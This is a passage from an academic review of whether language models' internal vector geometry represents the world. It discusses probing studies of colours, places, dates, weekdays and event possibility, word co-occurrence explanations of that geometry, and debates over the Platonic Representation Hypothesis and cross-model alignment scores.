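Ruyant's own answer is also open to challenge. If norms set by makers and established practice determine what a model represents, then it matters that developers train chatbots for factual accuracy and that people routinely use them to look things up. Ruyant treats using them this way as widespread misuse that vendors encourage. But if makers intend a practice and users share it, at some point it looks more like a norm than misuse.

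### Cameras and robots

The objection to text-only models has been that they have no contact with the world. Many current models also take in images, and some control robots, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this doesn't settle the matter, because a camera or a body doesn't guarantee the right kind of training.

Their example of visual input that doesn't help is CLIP, which learns from pictures and captions. Training pulls the vectors of a picture and its caption together and pushes mismatched ones apart. In their view, this links representations of words to representations of images, but the only standard of success is whether a picture and caption belong together. They doubt that this standard gives CLIP's states the function of tracking anything beyond the pairs.

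This is hard to reconcile with their argument from pre-training. If the most efficient way to predict text is to track the facts behind it, the most efficient way to match a photograph with "a dog on a beach" is presumably to track dogs and beaches. Images even have an advantage over text because, as Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge, a photograph of a dog preserves the dog's shape. Either CLIP is a better candidate than they allow, or prediction alone does less to establish functions than they hope.

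They have a clearer case with robots. In the SayCan system, a language model breaks down a request into steps, such as finding a sponge and wiping up a spill, and a separate controller carries them out. The language model learns nothing from whether the robot succeeds. Its states have the same functions as before engineers connected it to a robot, so the body adds nothing to what those states refer to.

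Other systems do learn from acting. Developers fine-tune models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA to turn camera images and instructions into movements that achieve a goal. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention newer examples, including Google's Gemini Robotics, which is also trained on information about the robot's own position and movements. Training preserves some of these models' states because they help a gripper close on a cup. These models are much closer to the frog, and they have the coupling that Cojocariu finds missing, because moving the cup changes the camera image. They wouldn't satisfy him completely, since he also requires experience and concern.

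Even for these robots, the benefit is limited to the states involved in their training. Success at picking up cups can give a state the function of tracking cups, but it doesn't give a function to the states associated with "Kraków", "uranium" or "justice". Those states still depend on text and human feedback, as they do in a model without a body.

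## Geometry measured inside language models

Theories of representation can set conditions for a structural match to count as content, but researchers have to measure whether the match exists and how close it is. They have done this for colours, places, dates, days of the week and whether an event could happen.

### Colour words and coloured samples

The CIELAB colour system gives each shade coordinates for its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. The distance between two shades corresponds to how different they look to people. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared this space with vectors from three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Using the names that 51 people had given to 330 colour samples, they placed each colour word at the average CIELAB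 position of the samples given that name. To get the models' vectors, they put each word into short sentences about ordinary objects and averaged the resulting vectors.

They then applied representational similarity analysis to the 18 most common colour words. BERT's best layer scored 0.24 on a scale where 1 means the two tables rank all the similarities in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Roughly speaking, the vectors matched the colours on which of two colours is more like a third in 62% of cases, against 50% for guessing. The match is statistically significant but loose. An older word-vector system, fastText, scored 0.23, so little of the match was due to anything new in BERT. The match also depended on how people use the words, and was worse for colour words that tend to occur in fixed combinations.

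### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from language models. They collected the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, along with smaller sets for the United States, New York City, works of art and entertainment, and newspaper headlines. They ran each name through models from the Llama 2 and Pythia families, took the activation vector at the name's last token, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude or the date. They trained only the probes, using finished models whose developers had not trained them to predict coordinates.

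They scored the probes on names left out of the probes' training, using

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect prediction gives 1. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, reached 0.91 for places worldwide, 0.84 for the year a historical figure died, and only 0.36 for places in New York. Larger models did better than smaller ones. More flexible probes that could fit curves added almost nothing, so a linear probe captures most of what is there to read. Asking the model where a place was made little difference, but putting ten random tokens in front of the name made the scores much worse.

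Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a probe could do well even if the model stored only which country each place is in, because the probe could learn where each country's centre is and put every place there. To test this, they retrained the probes, leaving out one country at a time. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were nearer to its true location than its own prediction was. This share rose from 7% to 16% when the place's country was left out, while guessing would give 50%. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own layout of places and that the probe memorises how to convert it into degrees.

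### Seven days on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the weekday circles through an automatic search, described in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few components from a large learned set. They grouped components that pointed in similar directions and examined the shape each group made. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found groups in which the days of the week and the months lay in order around a circle. They first picked out these groups by eye, which raises the concern that the relations were chosen after seeing the data. But when they scored 1,000 GPT-2 groups with statistical tests for shapes that don't break down into simpler parts, the days ranked 9th and the months 28th.

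They also thought the circle might represent time continuously, because the phrase "very late on Monday" moved the vector for Monday slightly towards Tuesday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this with exact clock times in Llama 3.1. The time of day turned the vectors by at most 6.3°, and adding "very rainy" had about as much effect. Neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Nearly all the variation with clock time lay in other directions. In almost 33,000 excerpts of ordinary web text, the weekday vectors fell into seven clusters with gaps between them. The circle is therefore a curve researchers drew through seven points. The points mirror the order of the days, but there is no evidence that a position halfway between Monday and Tuesday represents midnight.

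### Events that couldn't happen

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for something more ambitious, a property of whole sentences. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, they asked whether models separate events by how possible they are. Their main set of sentences came from *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025). Cooling a drink with ice is probable, cooling it with snow is improbable, cooling it with fire is impossible, and cooling it with yesterday is inconceivable, because the sentence makes no sense. People rated the likelihood of impossible and inconceivable events as about equal and near zero, but could still tell the two apart, so the difference between them isn't one of perceived likelihood.

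For each pair of categories, Lepori and colleagues took matched pairs of sentences, subtracted one sentence's activation vector at the full stop from the other's, and averaged the differences to get a direction v. To classify a new pair, they took the dot product of each sentence's vector with v and compared the results. They found the directions with one set of sentences and tested them on three others, which contained different sorts of violation. For example, the impossible events in the original set broke the laws of physics, while those in the new sets included being born with two wings.

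The study tested eleven models, and the method worked well in those with at least two billion parameters. Brown University's press release, *Do AI language models 'understand' the real world?* (2026), gives an accuracy of roughly 85% even for telling improbable events from impossible ones. A model's internal states can separate possible from impossible events more reliably than the probabilities it gives to sentences. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues found that under some conditions models give higher probabilities to sentences about impossible events, such as a brake giving a car a parking ticket, than to sentences about merely unlikely ones.

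The directions also tracked how doubtful people were that an event was possible. Lepori and colleagues used three of them to predict what percentage of people would call an event possible. Using vectors from the model Gemma 2 9B, they predicted 9% for cleaning a cloud (the actual figure was 5%), 67% for staying awake for five days (actual 53%), and 25% for staying awake for five years, well above the actual 5%. When they used sentence probabilities instead, all three predictions fell between 57% and 63%.

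This is an impressive match to human opinion. But people are nearly always right about questions such as whether fire can cool a drink, so the match doesn't show whether the geometry reflects opinion or fact. To separate the two, researchers would need to test events that most people wrongly believe to be possible or impossible.

### How word counts make circles and maps

Much of this geometry comes from how often words appear together, which researchers usually measure with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

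PMI(x, y) = log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))].

P(x) and P(y) are the probabilities that each word appears in a short stretch of text, and P(x, y) is the probability that both do. Suppose the probability is 0.01 for "ski" and 0.02 for "December", both much higher than in real text. If the words appeared independently, they would appear together with probability 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. If they appear together with probability 0.001, which is 5 times as high, their PMI is log 5, or about 1.61. Unrelated words have a PMI of 0, and words that appear together less often than by chance have a negative PMI.

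Karkada and colleagues start from an earlier result that, in word-vector systems such as word2vec, the dot product of two words' vectors (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) roughly equals the words' PMI. The shape the vectors form then follows from the PMI values. For example, if each of the four seasons has a PMI of 1 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −1 with the opposite season, the vectors (1, 0) for spring, (0, 1) for summer, (−1, 0) for autumn and (0, −1) for winter give exactly these values, and they lie on a circle in calendar order. In two dimensions, the only other solutions are rotations and reflections of this one.

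The seasons form a circle because each score depends only on how many steps apart two seasons are. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry and found that it holds approximately for the months in real text. If month m has the vector (cos 30m°, sin 30m°), the dot product of the vectors for months m and n is cos 30(m − n)°, which depends only on the gap between them. Karkada and colleagues proved that vectors for any such cycle combine circles of this kind. The main circle goes round once a year, and smaller ones go round two or more times and add ripples. Historical years don't repeat, so they lie on an open curve. For places, the strongest directions change slowly across the map, and a linear probe can combine them into latitude and longitude. These predictions agreed well with word vectors trained on Wikipedia and with the internal vectors of language models.

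Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the proof to other symmetries. In Bach's chorales, how often two chords occur near each other hardly changes if both move up by the same interval. From this and a related symmetry, they derived the positions of 24 chords, including the circle of fifths, and the predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine of 0.98. They also roughly recovered the positions of objects in the night sky from the word counts of four old astronomy books, with a median cosine of 0.68 with the true direction, an error of about 47°. Chords in a piece of music aren't about anything, so the same mathematics produces orderly geometry whether or not the symbols refer.

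### What the explanation leaves of the world

An experiment by Karkada and colleagues suggests that the circle of months depends on more than the words for months. When they removed all the counts of months appearing with other months and recomputed the vectors, the months still formed a circle in the right order. The rest of the vocabulary still carried the information. "Ski", for example, appears more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. A handful of such seasonal words was enough to restore the circle, but the numbers from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

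Karkada and colleagues explain this with a hidden variable, the time of year, which makes some words more likely and others less likely. Words that peak at similar times of year appear together more often, and this produces the symmetry. The hidden variable is a fact about the world. People ski in winter because there is snow, they write about it, and how often words appear together in their writing shapes the vectors. The theory therefore explains how text carries the world's structure to a system that has only text.

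Simple word counts already contain a map, which undercuts Gurnee and Tegmark's use of their maps as evidence that models learn more than a huge collection of superficial statistics. The places on the map don't have to exist, because a writer who keeps a consistent map in mind leaves the same kind of pattern in the text as real geography does. Gurnee and Tegmark cite work from 2012 by Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh, who reported that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth.

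The proofs cover only simple word-vector systems, whereas language models also adapt to context. Karkada and colleagues show this with "May", which can be a month or a verb. When a prompt makes clear that it means the month, the months' vectors form a better circle in later layers. The counts may therefore supply a rough layout that the model refines using context.

### Checking a probe

John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced the check with randomly assigned labels in 2019, calling it a control task and the difference in scores selectivity. Abdou and colleagues used it when they trained a linear map from vectors to CIELAB coordinates. They shuffled the colours among the samples ten times and subtracted the average score on the shuffled data from the score on the real data. BERT's best selectivity was 0.76, so the map hadn't simply memorised the answers. FastText scored nearly as high, at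 0.72. A control task can show that a probe hasn't just memorised its answers, but not where the information in the vectors came from.

One way to check how much of a probe's score comes from the model's training is to repeat the measurement on an untrained network, whose parameters are still random. Such a network has learned nothing about geography, but it gives every token its own vector, so the probe itself could learn that names containing "San" are often in the Americas. Only the amount by which the trained model's score exceeds the untrained network's is due to what the model learned.

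Comparing a language model with simple word vectors is a more demanding test, because those vectors do contain what can be learned from word counts. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) makes this comparison for the places and people in Gurnee and Tegmark's data, averaging the vectors of the words in each name.

| What the predictions use | R² for latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries, latitude / longitude | R² for year of death |
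|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.78 |
| The true country or century, and nothing else | 0.96 / 0.97 | none | 1.00 |

The language models clearly did better than GloVe. But R² is a poor test for a map here, since someone who knew only each place's country would score higher than all of them (last row). The word vectors also show how a probe can infer a location from text that contains no coordinates. Places further east had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", and southern places had vectors closer to that of "dengue".

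Averaging words also puts simple vectors at a disadvantage, because places with the same name get the same vector. Barenholtz tried Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector. On the places it covers, these vectors scored 0.79 for both coordinates, compared with about 0.9 for Llama 2. But Llama 2 was much more precise, with a median error of 758 km compared with 2,448 km. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, every set of vectors did worse than guessing the average location.

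The same study provides some evidence for a finer map. Barenholtz removed from Llama 2's vectors everything that a place's country could predict and trained a new probe on what was left. Within countries, the probe's predictions correlated with true latitude at 0.55 and true longitude at 0.53. Also removing what GloVe's word vectors could predict lowered these correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama 2 therefore has information that GloVe lacks about where places lie within a country. Barenholtz thinks this information could still come from richer associations between words, and the experiment can't exclude that.

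The same comparison weakens some newer findings. In 2026, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg reported a direction in 25 models that separates descriptions of pain from other sentences. Given one random sentence of each kind, the models' vectors rank the pain sentence higher 91–100% of the time. Barenholtz got 85–88% with averaged word vectors. The models do better, but the words in the sentences are enough to produce most of the separation.

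Probes for truth have a related weakness. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that probes trained to separate true statements from false ones failed on negated sentences. A probe that gives a high score to "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" and a low one to "Warsaw is the capital of France" may be detecting truth, or only that "Warsaw" and "Poland" are associated. In "Warsaw is not the capital of Poland", the names are still associated but the sentence is false, so a probe that scores it as true is not detecting truth.

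Lepori and colleagues included sentences that provide the same kind of test for possibility. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" contain the same words, so their averaged word vectors are identical. Directions in the larger models still separated such pairs. They also separated pairs in which the nonsensical sentence had the more fitting vocabulary, such as one where a microscope, rather than a traveller, funds scientific research. This is better evidence of structure beyond word association than any of the map results. But these pairs test only whether sense can be separated from nonsense, which is easier than separating the impossible from the improbable.

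### Which claims a probe supports

Probing supports the structural claim. The match is loose for colours, close for the rough layout of places, good for the order of the days, and fairly good for people's sense of what is possible.

Showing that a model uses its geometry takes other evidence. GPT-2 has circles for both days and months, which are ideal for calendar arithmetic. But when Engels and colleagues asked it questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, it got 8 of 49 day questions and 10 of 144 month questions right. Guessing would get about 7 and 12. Llama 3 8B got 143 of the 144 month questions right, but success doesn't show that a model used its circle. Gupta and colleagues cite 2026 work by Feucht and colleagues in which a model had a circular representation but did the calculation another way. Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral and Llama use their circles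 by intervening on the circles.

Probing also can't show whether the vectors are about cities or about the way people write about them. It would be more informative on the cases Barenholtz recommends, in which a text puts something where its name wouldn't suggest. If a probe placed the vector for "Paris" in Texas when the model read a story set in Paris, Texas, the model would at least be tracking which place the story concerns, and not just the words that usually appear near the name.

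Brown University concluded from Lepori's study that models understand the real world on a basic level. Lepori made the weaker claim that they have encoded "something like the causal constraints of the real world". The directions don't establish even that, because a model could have a direction that separates possible events from impossible ones and still be unable to work out why fire won't cool a drink.

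## Comparing geometry across models, senses and people

Researchers use probes to compare a model's geometry with a map or a calendar. They can also compare it with the geometry of another system, such as a network trained only on pictures, or with people's judgements of how similar things are. If systems that learned from different material end up with the same arrangement, we may be able to work out where the arrangement came from. Philosophers were already arguing in the 1990s about whether a shared arrangement would also show what the systems' states mean.

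### Positions and distances

In the 1980s, the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that the content of a brain state is its position in the space of the brain's possible activation patterns. Two people would mean similar things by "coffee" if the word produced brain states with similar positions. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that positions are comparable only within a single space. A network layer with 50 units has a 50-dimensional space, and no point in it has the same position as a point in the 70-dimensional space of a larger layer. Even if both layers had 50 units, someone would have to match the units in one to the units in the other. If units match when they stand for the same property, Churchland is assuming the sameness of content he was supposed to explain.

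In the late 1990s, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell suggested comparing distances instead. They trained small networks to sort colour samples into categories, varying the number of internal units and the colour encoding. Then they tabulated the distances between each network's vectors for the samples and correlated the tables, as in representational similarity analysis. The tables were highly correlated, so two networks can arrange the colours in nearly the same way even if their spaces have different dimensions. Churchland adopted this as his answer to Fodor and Lepore.

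It answers the question about dimensions well, but it leaves a gap in the theory of content. If one network places the twelve months evenly around a circle and another does the same with the hours on a clock, their tables of distances can be identical. March would then have the same content as three o'clock. Laakso and Cottrell avoided such cases because they gave all their networks the same colour samples and knew which vector belonged to which sample. Most later comparisons also depend on a list of shared items.

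### Two ways to score agreement

Researchers usually compare a language model with a vision model by running photographs through the vision model and their captions through the language model, then scoring how well the two sets of vectors match.

One common score is neighbour overlap. For each item i, find its k nearest neighbours in system A, written N_A(i), and in system B, written N_B(i). Count the items that are in both sets, divide by k, and average over all n items:

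overlap = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

The score is 1 if all the neighbours match. With k neighbours and n items, two unrelated systems score k/(n − 1) on average, which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,024 items.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes the whole arrangement into account. Subtract each system's average vector from all its vectors, then take the dot product of every pair of items. This gives a table of numbers Aᵢⱼ for one system and Bᵢⱼ for the other. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long lists:

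CKA = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σ Aᵢⱼ² × Σ Bᵢⱼ²).

It is also 1 for a perfect match, and it ignores rotations and changes of overall scale.

Two models can have a high nearest-neighbour overlap and a low CKA. Suppose one model places six cities along a line, with two Polish cities at 0 and 1, two French ones at 10 and 11, and two Japanese ones at 20 and 21. Another model uses the same positions but swaps the Polish pair with the French pair. Each city still has the same nearest neighbour, so the overlap for k = 1 is perfect. But CKA is only 0.25, because the swap changes which country is in the middle.

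### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on a wall. In this analogy, texts and photographs are the shadows, and the networks are supposed to recover the world that casts them.

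Huh and colleagues drew their main evidence from 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours among the captions matched vision models' nearest neighbours among the images. But the highest overlap was only 0.16, so on average fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. They left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or real disagreement. They also compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled each other more than the weaker ones did.

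They suggest three reasons for this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks should narrow the options. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which should stop large networks from each finding a different complicated one.

To say what the networks are converging on, Huh and colleagues describe an idealised world that consists of a sequence of separate events. Each event produces exactly one image and exactly one description, and no two events share either. A network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from observations paired at random. Under some further assumptions, the best such network has vectors whose dot products equal the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the observations, plus a constant. If snowfall and skiing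 happen together five times as often as chance would predict, so do pictures of them and descriptions of them. The images and the descriptions therefore have the same PMI as the events themselves:

⟨image a, image b⟩ − c₁ = PMI(event a, event b) = ⟨text a, text b⟩ − c₂,

where the angle brackets stand for dot products and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The two networks end up with the same geometry, apart from rotations and reflections, although neither has seen the other's data.

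The derivation depends on each event having its own image and description. But "a dog on a beach" fits countless photographs, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that two networks' representations can match only as far as their data contain the same information. Consistent with this, language models' representations matched those of vision models more closely when the captions were more detailed.

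They also tested the idea on colours, by computing colour vectors from how often colours occur near each other in photographs. The resulting layout was roughly the same as in text-trained models and in human colour perception. This is useful evidence about where the geometry comes from, because word choice doesn't affect which colours appear side by side in a photograph, although people still chose what to photograph.

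The derivation doesn't show what the shared geometry is about, since any other set of events with the same statistics would produce the same geometry. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers still don't agree on which "Platonic object" the networks are supposed to be converging on.

### Broad categories or fine detail

An overlap of 0.16 is hard to interpret because it depends on how many items are compared. If only two of 1,024 photographs show cars, any sensible model is likely to make them neighbours. With millions of photographs, a car's nearest neighbour in a vision model may be a car in the same pose, while in a language model it may be a caption that names the same make. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with ten neighbours, the overlap between a language model and a vision model was 0.135 on the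 original 1,024 items and 0.008 on a different collection of 15 million. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours, the agreement between text and images stayed about the same however many items they used. They concluded that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently. Sparse captions accounted for only part of this difference. Giving the language models longer descriptions of each picture increased agreement, but it levelled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the agreement between two vision models.

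They also checked whether better language models still had representations more similar to those of vision models, as Huh and colleagues had reported. Recent models no longer followed this trend when they measured ability with tests of reasoning and general knowledge, though it partly continued when they used text prediction or common sense, as Huh and colleagues had.

### Correcting for chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) raised the separate problem that larger models can get higher scores by chance. Their vectors have more dimensions, and CKA between two unrelated sets of vectors rises with the number of dimensions when the number of items is limited. Larger models also have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so a deeper model has more chances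 of a lucky match.

Their correction shuffles the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, recomputes the best match across all the layers, and repeats this many times. The score t that only 5% of the results exceed becomes the new zero point. A real score s turns into

(s − t) / (1 − t),

or 0 if s is below t. For example, a raw score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.2 becomes 0.25.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. However, the distances to those neighbours differed between models. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are near each other. The two hypotheses are compatible, since models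 that matched in their whole arrangement would also match in every neighbourhood.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) points out that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the paper uses a global score that ignores exact distances. It builds a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and counts the links that two models' trees share. This score also rose with model size after the correction, so the paper concludes that agreement extends to global structure.

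You et al. then gave less weight to a shared neighbour or link the more the distance between the items differed across the two models. At one setting, a 10% difference in distance reduces the weight from 1 to 0.39. Only 39% of the neighbour overlap and 35% of the tree overlap remained at this setting, and the advantage of larger models shrank as the weighting became stricter. They concluded that models converge more on which items are related than on the distances between them.

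### Whether global convergence is still open

In October, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argued that these studies disagree largely because they measure different things. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of the links that two models' trees shared, so the tree score mostly repeats neighbour overlap with k = 1. This weakens You and colleagues' evidence for global convergence, but not their finding about distances.

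Shi and colleagues also found that the correction can remove a real trend. The threshold depends on the layers whose vectors spread over the most dimensions, which aren't necessarily the layers that match best. Suppose a small model has a raw CKA of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.2, while a large one has a raw CKA of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4. Their corrected scores are 0.25 and about 0.17, so the small model appears to match better. Similarly, the correction changed the correlation between size and CKA in the LLaMA-1 family from 0.68 to −0.85. When they chose either the middle or the last layer in advance, the trend kept its direction in all four families they tested.

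They conclude that global convergence is still an open question, and their data don't support a stronger conclusion. Two of the four model families had only three sizes. In the BLOOMZ family, normalising the vectors differently changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.70 to −1.00. A trend that depends so much on a routine choice isn't good evidence for or against convergence.

Shi and colleagues also reinterpret the collapse that Koepke and colleagues reported. When the number of items grows but the number of neighbours stays the same, the comparison covers shorter distances, so the score can fall even if the models haven't changed. Koepke and colleagues say much the same about their own method. The two groups disagree mainly about how much fine-grained agreement a "shared representation" requires.

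After all these corrections, only the agreement about broad categories remains. This agreement supports the structural claim for categories such as cars and dogs, but it is much weaker evidence that text gives a model the same detailed picture of the world that a camera would.

### Learning a translation from examples

Another way to compare two systems is to learn a translation between their vectors and test it on new items. In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023) used pairs of words and images to find the rotation that best mapped a vision model's vectors onto a language model's. They then applied the rotation to images of things not in those pairs. For the best combinations of models, a correct word was among the 100 nearest, out of a vocabulary of 79,059, about 64% of the time. When they shuffled the words, the figure was below 1%.

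They argue that language models and vision models learn from independent data, so any similarity must come from the world. That is plausible for part of the similarity, but the data aren't independent enough to support the whole claim. The vision models that scored highest had learned to sort images into categories that people had defined and named. Li and colleagues left those categories out of the test, but the training may still have taught the models which differences people care about. A match within the nearest 100 words is also a loose standard. For pictures of the royal palm, the 100 nearest words included "palm tree", but also "palazzo" and "palaeography", which have little in common with "palm" except spelling.

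### Matching without paired data

Some researchers have removed the paired examples altogether. They give an algorithm a table of distances for each system and no information about which items correspond. It then has to find the pairing π under which the tables agree best, for example by minimising

Σ [D_A(i, j) − D_B(π(i), π(j))]²,

where D_A(i, j) is the distance between items i and j in system A.

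Schnaus and colleagues tried this with vision and language models in 2025. Ten categories can be paired in 3,628,800 ways, few enough for a computer to check them all. Ramidi and Scharp report that the best pairing was completely correct in some cases. Schnaus and colleagues also built an image classifier without using any labelled pictures. It correctly classified 51.1% of the images in a standard ten-category test, compared with 10% for guessing. The approach works for small sets of distinct categories, but Koepke and colleagues argue that it doesn't extend to large, realistic collections.

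A few known pairs make the task easier. In Aho and colleagues' study of word learning, a program had to match two new words to two new images by comparing their similarities to concepts it already knew. It was right about 80% of the time when it knew 21 concepts and 90% when it knew 83. Brett Roads and Bradley Love found that the correct match stands out more clearly as the number of concepts grows, even without known pairs.

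Text-embedding models turn a whole passage into one vector. Jha and colleagues (2025) developed vec2vec, a method that learns to translate vectors from one model's space into another's without being trained on paired vectors for the same passage. Ramidi and Scharp report that the translated vectors reached a cosine similarity of up to about 0.92 with the correct ones and kept enough information to reconstruct parts of the original text. This is strong evidence that text-trained models resemble each other, but little evidence about the world beyond text, because models that learn from similar writing can share whatever patterns it contains, true or false.

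Kawakita and colleagues (2024) took people's ratings of how similar 93 colours were to each other and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate the same colours. An algorithm then matched each model's ratings to people's without using the colours' identities. GPT-4's ratings matched those of people with typical colour vision very well, and GPT-3.5's matched less well. The similarities between colours were therefore enough to work out roughly which colour was which.

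Such studies compare answers rather than activation vectors. Du and colleagues also compared answers, using 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 objects in which people, ChatGPT and a version of Gemini picked the odd one out. The similarities implied by the models' choices agreed well with those implied by people's. A model could produce such answers from what people have written about colours and objects, whatever the geometry of its vectors. GPT-4 was also trained on images, so it isn't a clear case of learning about colour from text alone.

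### What a blind match says about Newman's objection

Newman proved that any two collections of the same size share a structure under some relation, so we learn almost nothing from a shared structure alone. The blind matches can seem to refute this, because the algorithm uses only structure and still finds the right pairing among millions.

The algorithm can do so because researchers have already chosen the candidate items, by supplying ten sets of pictures for the ten words, and the relation, by setting the algorithm to preserve distance. Fixing the relation had the same effect in the smaller example of four points and four towns, where it left only one perfect match out of 24. If the algorithm could use any relation among the pictures, all 3,628,800 pairings would be perfect, as Newman's proof shows.

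The results do show that the arrangement of colours, and of small sets of categories, is irregular enough to single out something close to the right mapping. That was in doubt, because many pairings might have fitted about equally well if the arrangements had been too regular or too noisy. If human colour space were perfectly symmetrical, for instance, a pairing that swapped red with green might fit as well as the correct one. But a philosopher who denies that structure can fix what a model's states are about will usually ask what picks out the candidates and the relation in the first place. The results can't settle that question, because the algorithm starts with both.

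Ramidi and Scharp apply the idea to Bender and Koller's octopus, which learns to imitate two islanders by listening to their messages. If the octopus also had a camera, it could turn its pictures into vectors and look for a transformation that lines them up with the vectors of the islanders' words. It could then use this transformation to produce an image of a coconut, although it has never seen one. Ramidi and Scharp think this could let the octopus find out what the islanders' words refer to.

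This is an ingenious reply to the claim that text contains no route to the things people talk about, but it works only if the octopus films enough of those things. If the camera were on the sea floor, it would film fish and seaweed, and the algorithm would still return the best pairing it could find, even if most of the islanders' words matched none of the pictures. The reply also doesn't show that the octopus's words referred to anything before it had the camera. Similarly, someone who has memorised an ancient inscription doesn't yet know what it means, even though it may contain enough information for codebreakers to decipher it.

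### Five claims about a shared structure

Ramidi and Scharp think that Huh and colleagues run together five claims:

- Representational alignment: vectors from different languages and media have a structure in common.
- Convergent alignment: they have more and more in common.
- Accuracy: the common structure represents the world accurately.
- Increasing accuracy: it is becoming more accurate.
- The Platonic claim: it represents reality at its most fundamental level.

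The other four all depend on representational alignment, but they are largely independent of each other. For instance, the common structure could become more accurate without growing. The dispute over CKA and neighbour overlap is mostly about convergent alignment. Neither score measures accuracy, because both compare models only with each other. Two models that had learned the same mistake would get a perfect score.

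Ramidi and Scharp accept representational alignment, reject the Platonic claim and take no position on the rest. Their simplest counterexample to the Platonic claim is the dragon, which has a place in the common structure but doesn't exist. They add that the framework of Huh and colleagues can't describe this case, because it starts from events that people observe, and nobody has observed a dragon. But Huh and colleagues allow an "event" to be anything that links observations, even if it has no physical meaning, so writing and drawing dragon stories would qualify. On that reading, the shared structure may be a structure of stories and pictures.

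Some of what people say about real things also reflects how they perceive or measure them. If you warm one hand and cool the other, then put both in water at room temperature, the water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. A rise from 5°C to 10°C looks like a doubling, but in Fahrenheit the same rise is from 41° to 50°. Descriptions like "hot" and "twice as hot" can have a stable place in every language without referring to anything fundamental.

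These are good arguments against the Platonic claim, but Huh and colleagues may not need it. Their formal proposal concerns a statistical model of whatever produces our observations, which could be quite superficial. And someone can think that a model's vectors are about cities without believing that cities are fundamental. The important claim for that person is that the vectors are accurate, which Ramidi and Scharp leave open.

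Ramidi and Scharp explain the agreement by the causal route from things through human experience to text, and they extend this explanation to photographs and recordings. If one person photographs a dog and another describes it, the photograph and the description both trace back to the same dog. Ramidi and Scharp also consider less interesting explanations. The methods that produce the vectors might impose a common form on any data, human brains might impose one on whatever people write or photograph, or the structure might be peculiar to life on Earth. The comparison with shuffled data is evidence that the methods alone aren't responsible, because they produce almost no match when the pairs are wrong. But the comparison can't separate the world's contribution from that of human brains, because people chose and produced nearly all the data on both sides.

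### Why agreement doesn't fix content

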